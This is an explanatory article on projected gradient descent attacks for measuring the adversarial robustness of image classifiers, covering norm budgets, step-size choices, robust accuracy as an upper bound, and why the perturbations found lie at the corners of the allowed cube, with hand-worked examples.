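# Projected gradient descent in adversarial robustness evaluation and where the perturbations it finds lie

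## Adversarial perturbations and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer on it. In the standard example, changing a photograph's pixels by an amount too small for a person to see causes an image classifier that had labelled it correctly to report an unrelated object. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such changes. Researchers usually measure it by attacking the model, and most start with projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters the input in many small steps, each in a direction that increases the model's error, while keeping the total change under a fixed limit. The robustness score is the share of test images that the model still gets right. PGD does not find every harmful change, and the ones it does find have a good deal in common, so the score depends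 on the attack as well as on the model.

An image classifier takes an image x, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and returns a number called a logit for each of C classes. It predicts the class with the largest of these logits, f₁(x) to f_C(x). Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, d is usually 150,528. The true class of x is y, and a perturbation δ is a list of d changes to add to the image. The perturbed image x + δ is an adversarial example if the attacker is allowed to use δ and some class other than y has the largest logit.

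The threat model determines which changes those are. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker usually wants any wrong answer, but in a targeted attack wants one particular wrong class. Most evaluations are white-box, meaning that the attacker has the complete model, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. Few real attackers have that much access, but a model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands one who can only send it queries, and the reverse does not hold. Assuming a strong attacker also has a benefit that has little to do with security, which is finding rare failures that random testing is likely to miss. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance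 of exposing the fault, but someone deliberately looking for it may find it quickly.

### Norms and budgets

Capabilities come down to how large δ may be, and that requires a way to measure size. Three norms are common:

- the ℓ∞ norm, max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single coordinate;
- the ℓ2 norm, √(Σ δᵢ²), is ordinary Euclidean length;
- the ℓ1 norm, Σ |δᵢ|, is the sum of all the changes.

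The budget ε is the largest size a perturbation may have, and the norm ball is the set of all perturbations within that budget. This set is a round ball in ℓ2 and a cube in ℓ∞, where each coordinate can range between −ε and +ε independently of the others. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, set the budgets that most later work has used: 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The ℓ∞ budgets are multiples of 1/255 because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 may therefore shift every value in the image by up to eight levels.

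The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different perturbations. Shifting all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. However, the ℓ2 budget allows an attacker to change one colour value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Under both budgets, every value of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be an image.

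Croce and colleagues took their thresholds from earlier work, which aimed for a budget small enough to leave the true class unchanged. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the CIFAR-10 threshold, 8/255, is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors caught the altered images almost every time, while other attacks with similar success rates were much harder to detect. This is a good reason not to treat a leaderboard score as a forecast of how a deployed system will fare. Detectability matters less in worst-case testing, where a wrong answer inside the cube is a failure even if a detector would have flagged the image. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attacks match real threats poorly, but they expect a model that fails against them to fail under more realistic threat models too.

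### Two optimisation problems

With a norm and a budget in hand, an evaluator can ask either of two questions, which Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, set side by side. One fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging perturbation inside it:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

The other fixes the damage and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes it:

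minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to maxᵢ≠ᵧ fᵢ(x + δ) ≥ fᵧ(x + δ) and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

L in the first problem is a surrogate loss. The evaluator wants to know whether the model misclassifies x + δ, but a yes-or-no answer has no slope for a gradient method to follow, so the attack maximises a smooth function instead. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. Cross-entropy tracks misclassification only loosely. With ten classes, a model can be right when it gives the true class a probability of 0.2, if every other class gets less, and wrong when it gives the true class 0.45, if another class gets 0.5. The correct prediction then has the higher loss. The margin loss, maxᵢ≠ᵧ fᵢ(x + δ) − fᵧ(x + δ), avoids this problem because it is positive exactly when the model is wrong.

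Solving the second problem gives the robustness radius of x, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. An adversarial example exists within the budget when the radius is no larger than ε, so an exact solution to either problem helps with the other. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that a solver for fixed budgets can find the radius by binary search. PGD addresses the first problem, while minimum-norm attacks address the second and produce a robustness curve, which gives a score at every budget instead of at only one.

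### A linear classifier by hand

For a linear model both problems have exact solutions that fit on a few lines. Take two classes and a single logit z = w·x + b, with the model answering "positive" when z > 0, and suppose x really is positive. The attacker wants z as low as possible. Adding δ changes z by w·δ = Σ wᵢδᵢ, and under an ℓ∞ budget each term is a separate problem. To make wᵢδᵢ as negative as possible, set δᵢ to −ε where wᵢ is positive and to +ε where it is negative. The worst perturbation is therefore

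δ = −ε · sign(w), and it lowers the logit by ε Σ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁.

Suppose w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = −0.5 and x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Then the logit z is 0.25 and the model classifies x correctly. With ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), which lowers z by 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35 to −0.10, so the model misclassifies the perturbed input. The robustness radius is the budget ε at which z reaches zero, 0.25 / 3.5 ≈ 0.071.

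Every coordinate of this perturbation is +ε or −ε, so the perturbation lies at a corner of the cube. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best δ is proportional to −w, so coordinates with larger weights change more. Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker applies the whole budget to the coordinate with the largest weight. The pixel-range constraint can also move the perturbation away from a corner. If a pixel is already at 0 and the formula would lower it further, the best allowed change to that pixel is zero. With more than two classes, the evaluator repeats the calculation for each wrong class j, using the difference between the weights of j and those of y, and keeps the most damaging result.

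In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this calculation to explain why tiny changes do so much harm. If the weights have average magnitude m, the logit moves by ε·m·d, which grows with the number of coordinates even though no single change gets larger. With d = 3,072, ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, the shift is about 0.96. Random noise has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If the weights are all of equal size, choosing each sign by coin flip gives a typical shift of about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the worst-case perturbation on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. That budget is about eight times the CIFAR-10 one, and the images are nearly pure black and white.

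They also argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly. This claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave significantly non-linearly even within a small perturbation of an input, and more so along the direction of the gradient's sign than along random directions. The gradient at x therefore describes a network's behaviour only near x, and one step to a corner of the cube may not reach the worst point.

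### Why exact answers are out of reach for large networks

Much of the difficulty comes from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once we know which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is linear and the problem is easy again. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and an exact method may have to work through many of them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

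Small networks can sometimes be verified, because many of their ReLUs stay on, or stay off, across the whole norm ball. For one classifier of handwritten digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest. Verification now works on larger networks, but not on ones as large as those people deploy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 60,000 checks on six convolutional networks trained to make their robustness provable. The winning program had 1,000 seconds for each check and left 2,994 unfinished. For the worst of the six networks, at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it proved 60.28% of the images robust and ran out of time on 14.33%, so the true figure is between 60.28% and 74.61%. The competition also included vision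 transformers, a more recent type of image model, but the benchmark's designers cut them down to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters.

### Robust accuracy and the upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. The allowed perturbations include the zero perturbation, so an input that the model misclassifies unchanged counts as a failure. Robust accuracy is hard to measure because an attack tries only some of the allowed perturbations.

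Suppose a model correctly classifies 100 unperturbed images, and an attack fools it on 40 of them. If 10 of the other 60 have an adversarial example within the budget that the attack did not find, the evaluator reports a robust accuracy of 60% when the true value is 50%. A second attack that succeeds on seven of those ten would lower the reported figure to 53%. No attack can lower it below 50%, because each success comes with a perturbation that anyone can check by running the model on it. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and extra effort either lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

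Now take another model that really is robust on 60 images. The same attack fools it on the other 40, so the report is again 60%, and a reader can't tell the two models apart from their reports. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, make this complaint about current benchmarks, where a high score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define obscurity as the model's true worst-case loss minus the loss that a particular attack achieves, and they showed that it can be large. PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence that scored 75% under its original evaluation, fell below 10% under stronger attacks, and an ImageNet defence that also scored 75% fell to zero. A third model originally scored 47%, well below PixelDefend, but its score hardly changed under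 the stronger attacks.

Today's leaderboard figures come from stronger attacks, but they are upper bounds too. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 RobustBench models under AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and has a measured robust accuracy of 75.28%. The average robust accuracy of the 98 models in that category is 53.44%.

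### Adversarial training

The model that held at 47% owed its robustness to adversarial training, which is also how the models in Bunzel's collection got theirs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem over the model's weights θ:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximise L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over allowed δ ].

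The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, the same as the evaluator's first problem. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of training images, PGD runs for a few steps to find a perturbation for each image. The training program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed batch, and the attack starts afresh on the next batch against the adjusted model. This method lowers ordinary accuracy. Bunzel reports an average drop of 7.59 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, compared with undefended models of the same or a closely related architecture.

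PGD only approximates the solution to the inner problem, and developers usually stop it early to save time. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model withstands every allowed perturbation of the training images, as it would if the inner problem were solved exactly. Liang and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may be robust only to the patterns of perturbation it met during training. Evaluating that model with PGD tests it on much the same patterns.

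## The projected gradient descent attack step by step

At each step, PGD computes the gradient g of the loss at the current perturbation δ. The d entries of g give the rate at which the loss changes with each input coordinate. PGD then moves δ a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, brings the result back into the allowed set if it has left it, and repeats the process from there. The name "descent" is slightly misleading, because the attack increases the loss. It comes from the habit in optimisation of stating problems as minimisations, since increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.

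### The steepest step under each norm

For a small change s, the loss rises by about g·s = Σ gᵢsᵢ. The best step of size α is the s that makes this sum largest while ‖s‖ ≤ α. This is the linear classifier's problem again, with the gradient playing the part of the weights. Under ℓ∞ each coordinate therefore moves the full α in the direction of its own gradient:

s = α · sign(g), which raises the loss by about α‖g‖₁.

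Under ℓ2, g·s equals ‖g‖₂ times ‖s‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when s points along g:

s = α · g / ‖g‖₂, which raises the loss by about α‖g‖₂.

With gradient g = (2, −1, 3) and step size α = 2, the ℓ∞ step is (2, −2, 2) and the ℓ2 step is about (1.07, −0.53, 1.60). The ℓ∞ step uses only the sign of each coordinate, so a coordinate with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 1,000. Both formulas discard the overall length of the gradient, so α alone determines how far the attack moves. Mądry and colleagues took signs for this reason, since it made the step size easier to choose.

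The pattern extends to other ℓp budgets, where the best step raises the loss by α‖g‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, prove the matching result for a linear classifier, whose robustness radius in ℓp is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q. The ℓ1 step, which changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient, works badly as an attack on large images. It failed when Godfrey and colleagues tried it on ImageNet, probably because 16 steps can change at most 16 of the 150,528 coordinates.

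### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes a single ℓ∞ step that spends the whole budget:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

Because a network's slope can change before the step reaches the corner, the remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one:

δ ← P( δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x + δ), y)) ),

where P, the projection, returns its argument to the nearest point of the allowed set. This is PGD in ℓ∞. Mądry and colleagues credit the iterated form to earlier work by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio.

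The two attacks can give very different scores. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version at ε = 8/255:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM-altered images more accurately than unaltered ones. FGSM produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network had learned to recognise them. It had no resistance to a multi-step attack.

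### The full algorithm

The user supplies the image x and its class y, a budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps T and a number of runs R. For each image, the attack works as follows.

1. Draw a random starting perturbation inside the norm ball. For ℓ∞, draw each coordinate uniformly between −ε and +ε. Clip the resulting image to the pixel range.
2. Run the model forward on x + δ. If the answer is wrong, save δ and stop.
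3. Run the model backward to obtain the gradient g.
4. Take the steepest step: v = δ + α · sign(g) for ℓ∞, or v = δ + α · g/‖g‖₂ for ℓ2.
5. Project v onto the norm ball.
6. Clip the pixels of x + v to between 0 and 1, and let δ be the change that remains.
7. Return to instruction 2 until the attack has taken T steps, then test the last perturbation.
8. If it has not succeeded, restart from a new random perturbation, up to R runs in all. Count the image as robust only if every run fails.

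Both projections have simple formulas. For ℓ∞, cut each coordinate back to the budget separately:

P(v)ᵢ = min(ε, max(−ε, vᵢ)).

For ℓ2, shrink the whole perturbation if it is too long:

P(v) = v · min(1, ε/‖v‖₂).

The pixel-range constraint then gives δᵢ = min(1, max(0, xᵢ + vᵢ)) − xᵢ.

In ℓ∞, each of the two constraints limits every coordinate to an interval, so clipping to one interval and then the other gives the nearest point that satisfies both. In ℓ2, shrinking the perturbation to length ε and then clipping to the pixel range gives a point that satisfies both constraints but may not be the nearest one. For example, suppose ε = 0.5, the perturbation is v = (0.5, 0.5), and the first pixel is already at its maximum of 1. Shrinking gives about (0.35, 0.35) and clipping gives (0, 0.35), but (0, 0.5) is also allowed and is closer to v. If the attack has steps left, they can recover the lost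 length.

Implementations differ in how they project the perturbation and where they start. Godfrey and colleagues shrink the whole perturbation in ℓ∞ too. With a budget of 8, that turns (10, 2, −4) into (8, 1.6, −3.2), whereas clipping each coordinate separately gives (8, 2, −4) and leaves the other two unchanged. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, makes the random start optional, and some researchers start from the unaltered image. Restarts are then pointless because every run would be identical. The same update works on models that take text along with an image. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes an ℓ∞ attack that holds the text prompt fixed and changes only the pixels.

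Many programs omit the stopping test and always run all T steps. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found this in the standard PGD implementations of three popular libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART. Running every step wastes time, and the attack can fail after succeeding if it finds an adversarial example and then moves off it before the end.

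### A run by hand

Take an image of three pixels with values 120, 4 and 200 on the 0–255 scale, and write u for the perturbation on the same scale. The budget of 8/255 is then 8 levels and the step of ε/4 is 2 levels. The second pixel can fall by only 4 levels before it reaches zero. Suppose the model's margin loss, which is positive when the model is wrong, is

L(u) = 2u₁ − u₂ − 3|u₃ + 1| − 16.

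A small ReLU network can compute this function, because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). The loss on the unaltered image is −19, so the model classifies it correctly. The gradient is always +2 for the first pixel and −1 for the second. For the third, it is +3 when u₃ is below −1 and −3 when u₃ is above −1. Suppose the random start is (3, 1, −4).

| Step | Gradient | After the step | After projection and clipping | Loss |
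|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (3, 1, −4) | −20 |
| 1 | (2, −1, 3) | (5, −1, −2) | (5, −1, −2) | −8 |
| 2 | (2, −1, 3) | (7, −3, 0) | (7, −3, 0) | −2 |
| 3 | (2, −1, −3) | (9, −5, −2) | (8, −4, −2) | +1 |

At step 3, the projection cuts the first coordinate from 9 to 8, the pixel-range constraint raises the second from −5 to −4, and the model's answer becomes wrong. The third coordinate has passed its best value, −1, and reversed direction.

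FGSM fails on this image. The gradient at u = 0 is (2, −1, −3), so the attack moves to (8, −8, −8), which clipping changes to (8, −4, −8). The loss there is −17, hardly better than at the start, because the third coordinate is seven levels past its best value.

PGD can fail too. Changing the constant from −16 to −18 makes the model a little harder to fool. The attack then reaches (8, −4, −2), steps to (8, −4, 0), and alternates between these two points forever, with a loss of −1 at both. It never reaches (8, −4, −1), an adversarial example with a loss of +2. A smaller step would help, and a restart might too. If the third coordinate starts at −3.2 instead of −4, it reaches −1.2 on the third step, where the loss is +1.4.

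### What the settings cost

Each step takes one forward pass to compute the model's prediction and one backward pass to compute the gradient. An image that the attack never breaks therefore takes T × R passes of each kind. The stopping test adds almost no computation, because it uses the prediction from a forward pass that the next step needs anyway, and only the last perturbation requires an extra one. Attacking 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with 20 steps and one run takes at most 200,000 forward and backward passes. With 1,000 steps, which Doldo and colleagues describe as the long-standing recommendation, it takes up to 10 million. Adversarial training runs the attack on every batch, so with seven PGD steps it takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

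Most of this effort goes to images that the attack never breaks. Across 12 defended models, Doldo and colleagues found that the median broken image took only two or three steps, although some images need thousands. On one ImageNet model, the attack took 29.1 million steps, nearly all of them on images it failed to break. Many of those steps repeat earlier ones. PGD with a fixed step is deterministic after its starting point, so if it returns to a perturbation it has already tried, as in the second version of the three-pixel example, it repeats the same loop until it runs out of steps. Doldo and colleagues stopped the attack at the first repeat, which reduced the 29.1 million steps to 2.7 million and left the measured robust accuracy unchanged at 58.15%. The reduction depends on the model, and it was under 2% on two CIFAR-100 models because the attack seldom repeated itself.

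The step size and the number of steps have to suit each other. Their product, αT, is the farthest that any coordinate can travel in ℓ∞. A coordinate that starts at 0 needs to travel ε to reach the boundary, and one that starts at −ε needs 2ε to reach the opposite side. When Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy at a range of budgets, they set α to 2.5ε/T so that the attack could reach the boundary from any start and still move along it. Other common settings allow very different distances:

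| Evaluation | Steps | Step size | Total travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, handwritten digits (MNIST), ε = 0.3 | 40 | 0.01 | 1.3ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 7 | ε/4 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 evaluation | 20 | ε/4 | 5ε |
| Doldo and colleagues | up to 1,000 | ε/4 | 250ε |

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of the paths that PGD takes, still uses twenty steps of ε/4, with one random start, and describes the step size as consistent with common practice. The loss levelled off before the twentieth step, which shows only that the attack had stopped making progress. In the harder version of the three-pixel example, the loss also levels off just short of an adversarial example.

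No step size is best for every model. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares steps from ε down to ε/75 over 150 iterations and chooses ε/10 for ℓ∞ and ε/4 for ℓ2. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on dozens of defended models and found that the best choice varied between models. A step of 2ε sends every coordinate with a non-zero gradient to the edge of its range, so the attack can only jump between corners. This was much worse than smaller steps on most models but best on a few whose gradients were misleading. Croce and Hein liken the attack in those cases to an informed random search. They concluded that the attack should adjust its own step size as it runs.

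More steps and more restarts both lower the measured accuracy but require more computation. On their adversarially trained MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy with one run of 40 steps and 91.8% with one run of 100. Twenty runs of 40 steps lowered accuracy to 90.4%, and twenty runs of 100 steps lowered it to 89.3%. That is 3.9 percentage points below the result for a single 40-step run, and it required up to 50 times as many passes through the network.

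### Steps too small to use the budget

When αT is less than ε, an attack that starts from the unaltered image cannot reach the boundary, so the score reported for budget ε comes from testing a smaller budget. Godfrey and colleagues encountered this problem while measuring how PGD's success depends on the budget and on the number of coordinates the attacker may change. With some standard step sizes, the perturbations stopped well short of ε, which would have spoiled the comparison.

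They derived new step sizes by treating the attack as a random walk. In ℓ2, T steps of length α in unrelated directions give an expected squared length of α²T, so reaching ε requires α = ε/√T. In ℓ∞, each coordinate is a sum of T steps of +α or −α, with a typical size of α√T. Across d coordinates, the largest sum is about α√T · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/d), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For ImageNet, Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/d) is about 4.36, so they set α = ε/(4.36√T). They doubled both results to be safe. With their 16 steps, the step size is ε/2 for ℓ2 and about 0.115ε for ℓ∞, compared with 0.156ε under Mądry and colleagues' rule.

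Godfrey and colleagues say that the random-walk assumption is almost certainly false, since successive gradients are related. The ℓ∞ rule is also designed to bring only the largest coordinate to ε. If the steps were random, a typical coordinate would travel less than half that far, even after the doubling. In practice, a coordinate reaches ε in nine steps if its gradient keeps the same sign, but may never get there if the sign keeps changing.

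*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) shows how this problem can distort a comparison between attacks. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked small neural networks that detect phishing links and network intrusions from tables of features. They gave PGD ten steps of 0.01 and tested nine budgets, evenly spaced up to 0.30. PGD was weaker than FGSM, which is odd because PGD repeats FGSM in smaller steps. They then varied the step size. Their robustness index is the model's average accuracy over the range of budgets, so a stronger attack gives a lower number. The table shows the index for the intrusion data, along with the number of budgets larger than the distance ten steps can cover.

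| Attack | Total travel | Budgets out of reach | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 8 of 9 | 0.776 |
| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 6 of 9 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 3 of 9 | 0.724 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.50 | none | 0.679 |
| PGD, step 0.10 | 1.00 | none | 0.674 |
| FGSM | ε | none | 0.713 |

PGD becomes a stronger attack than FGSM once its steps can add up to the largest perturbation budget. At the smallest step size, it barely lowers the model's accuracy, which was about 0.774 without any attack.

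Rajhans and Khawarev explain the result differently, but both parts of their explanation are mistaken. Projection leaves an overshooting coordinate exactly on the boundary, so PGD can use a small budget in full. They claim instead that ten steps of 0.01 overshoot a small budget and that clipping then keeps the perturbation from reaching the boundary. At a budget of 0.30, the ten steps add up to only 0.10, not to the full ε as they claim. They also attribute the effect to scaling every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the same arithmetic applies to pixels. They recommend setting the step to ε/T for each budget, which is an improvement but leaves no margin, so a coordinate starting from zero reaches the boundary only if its gradient never changes sign.

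### The claim that PGD is a universal first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached similar losses from a great many random starts. They conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the gradients of the loss with respect to the input, would reach a significantly higher loss. They called PGD a "universal" adversary among first-order methods, and concluded that a network trained to withstand it would withstand a range of attacks that included every approach then in use. They compared the idea to modern cryptography, which is designed to be secure only against attackers with limited computing power. They limited their attacker to gradients instead, which seemed reasonable when almost everyone in machine learning optimised with gradients.

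Madry et al. acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist, but they expected first-order methods to have trouble finding them. Part of their evidence was a second white-box attack, which used a margin loss. The CIFAR-10 network had 46.8% accuracy under this attack, compared with 45.8% under ordinary PGD. This is a limited test because the second attack was also PGD and differed mainly in its loss function.

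The conjecture concerns the height of the loss, and a high cross-entropy does not guarantee a wrong answer. It also assumes that the evaluator has chosen the settings well. In Rajhans and Khawarev's experiment, FGSM, also a first-order attack, beat PGD when the steps were too small. The conjecture does not cover attacks that use no gradients, but the broader conclusion about every approach then in use does, and one such attack soon cast doubt on that conclusion. The first version of the paper reported that the MNIST network, which had trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, kept good accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations as large as 4.5. In a later version, Mądry and colleagues reported that PGD had greatly overestimated this robustness, because an attack that used only the model's answers showed the network to be much more fragile. They suggested that the network had learned filters that cut off pixel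 values at a threshold, which would mask the gradients PGD needs.

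## Why the perturbations found lie at the edge and corners of the allowed set

Under an ℓ∞ budget, a PGD run with enough steps nearly always ends with a perturbation of size exactly ε. Such a perturbation is on the boundary of the allowed cube, where at least one coordinate equals +ε or −ε. At a corner, every coordinate does, which for a CIFAR-10 image means all 3,072.

A perturbation can use its full budget without being near a corner, as (ε, 0, 0, …, 0) does. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022), which studies the whole set of harmful perturbations instead of a single example, considers only the corners, on the grounds that strong attacks like PGD nearly always use their full budget. PGD's perturbations do tend towards the corners, but using the full budget doesn't explain why. Almost any long sequence of sign steps reaches the edge, whatever the model, whereas getting close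 to a corner with small steps requires gradients that mostly keep their signs.

### Why a nearly linear loss is highest at a corner

If the loss is close to linear across the whole cube, with gradient g, the argument for the linear classifier applies, and the best perturbation is the corner with δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) in every coordinate. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) reaches the same conclusion through linear programming, using the fact that a linear function on a bounded region with flat sides always has a maximum at one of the region's vertices. The paper describes FGSM as solving one linear programme, using the gradient at the unaltered image, and PGD as solving a new one at every step. This description fits PGD only loosely, because each PGD step moves a distance α instead of going all the way to the solution.

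The loss does not have to be exactly linear. Hold all the coordinates but one fixed, and suppose that the loss along the remaining one is gᵢδᵢ − ½cδᵢ², where c measures how quickly the slope falls. This curve peaks at δᵢ = gᵢ/c. With c positive, the peak is inside the allowed range only if

|gᵢ| < cε.

Along a coordinate with a steep slope, the loss is therefore still highest at the edge, and it peaks in between only if the slope is small compared with the curvature. A smaller budget makes this condition harder to meet, so fewer coordinates have an interior peak. If c is negative, the curve bends upwards and its highest point is always at one end. Any loss that bends upwards or is straight along every coordinate has a maximum at a corner, since moving each coordinate in turn to the end where the loss is higher never lowers it. The cross-entropy of a linear classifier is an example.

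Godfrey and colleagues provide indirect evidence that real networks are close enough to linear for this argument to apply. They let PGD change only a random fraction ρ of an ImageNet image's coordinates and varied the budget ε. A linear loss would rise by about ρε‖g‖₁, so the attack's success should depend only on the product ρε. When they plotted the success rate against this product, the curves for different fractions almost coincided. Changing a tenth of the coordinates with ten times the budget worked about as well as changing all of them with the original budget.

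This result comes from averages over many images, so it cannot show that each coordinate's gradient keeps its sign. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found that networks behave non-linearly even near an input, which is compatible with this result because a slope can change greatly in size without changing sign.

### How sign steps reach the edge

The shape of the loss determines where the best perturbation is, but the update rule also pushes coordinates outwards. A coordinate whose gradient never changes sign moves by α at every step, however small the gradient, until projection stops it at the edge.

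Doldo and colleagues usually start PGD at zero with a step of ε/4, so each coordinate can take only nine values, the multiples of ε/4 from −ε to +ε. PGD therefore moves over a grid of 9³⁰⁷² points, of which 2³⁰⁷² are corners. The table shows the values of three coordinates in multiples of ε. Coordinate A always has a positive gradient. The loss peaks at 0.6 along coordinate B, so its gradient is positive below that value and negative above it. Coordinate C has a positive gradient for three steps and a negative one afterwards, because changes elsewhere in the image have altered its effect on the loss.

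| After step | A: sign never changes | B: peak at 0.6 | C: sign reverses once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | −1 |

A reaches the edge on the fourth step. B moves back and forth around its peak and never gets there. C reverses, crosses the whole range and reaches the opposite edge on the tenth step. A single change of sign therefore delays a coordinate, and repeated changes can keep it from ever reaching the edge.

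The update also limits where PGD can stop. Unless its gradient is exactly zero, a coordinate between −ε and +ε moves by up to α at the next step, and a coordinate at −ε or +ε stays there only if its gradient points outwards. PGD with a fixed step can therefore stop only at a corner, apart from coordinates that have zero gradient or are held at a pixel-range limit. Otherwise it keeps moving, often in a cycle on the boundary.

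Reaching the boundary requires much less than this. Suppose a coin flip decided the sign of every step. A coordinate starting at zero would have a one in eight chance of moving the same way four times in a row and reaching the edge. About 384 of the 3,072 coordinates would do so, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 10¹⁷⁸. In the long run, each coordinate would be equally likely to take any of the nine values, so only about 22% (two-ninths) would be at ±ε at any one time. A much higher share at this step size suggests that the gradients consistently push coordinates in the same directions.

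### What the volume of the cube explains

Another possible explanation is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional cube is close to its boundary. Doldo and colleagues suspected that this was why they saw PGD cycle on the boundary of the cube but never in its interior.

The statement about volume is correct. *Packing, coding, and ground states* (2016), an introduction to the geometry of packing problems, explains it by shrinking a body by 1% in every direction, which leaves 0.99ⁿ of its volume in n dimensions. For CIFAR-10,

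0.99³⁰⁷² ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The largest coordinate, in absolute value, of a perturbation drawn uniformly at random from the cube is therefore below 0.99ε with probability about 4 in 10¹⁴. For ImageNet the probability is about 1 in 10⁶⁵⁷. A round ball in high dimensions also has most of its volume near its surface. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) points out that a fraction rᵈ of the volume of a d-dimensional unit ball lies within distance r of the centre. When d is large, this fraction is close to zero even if r is close to 1.

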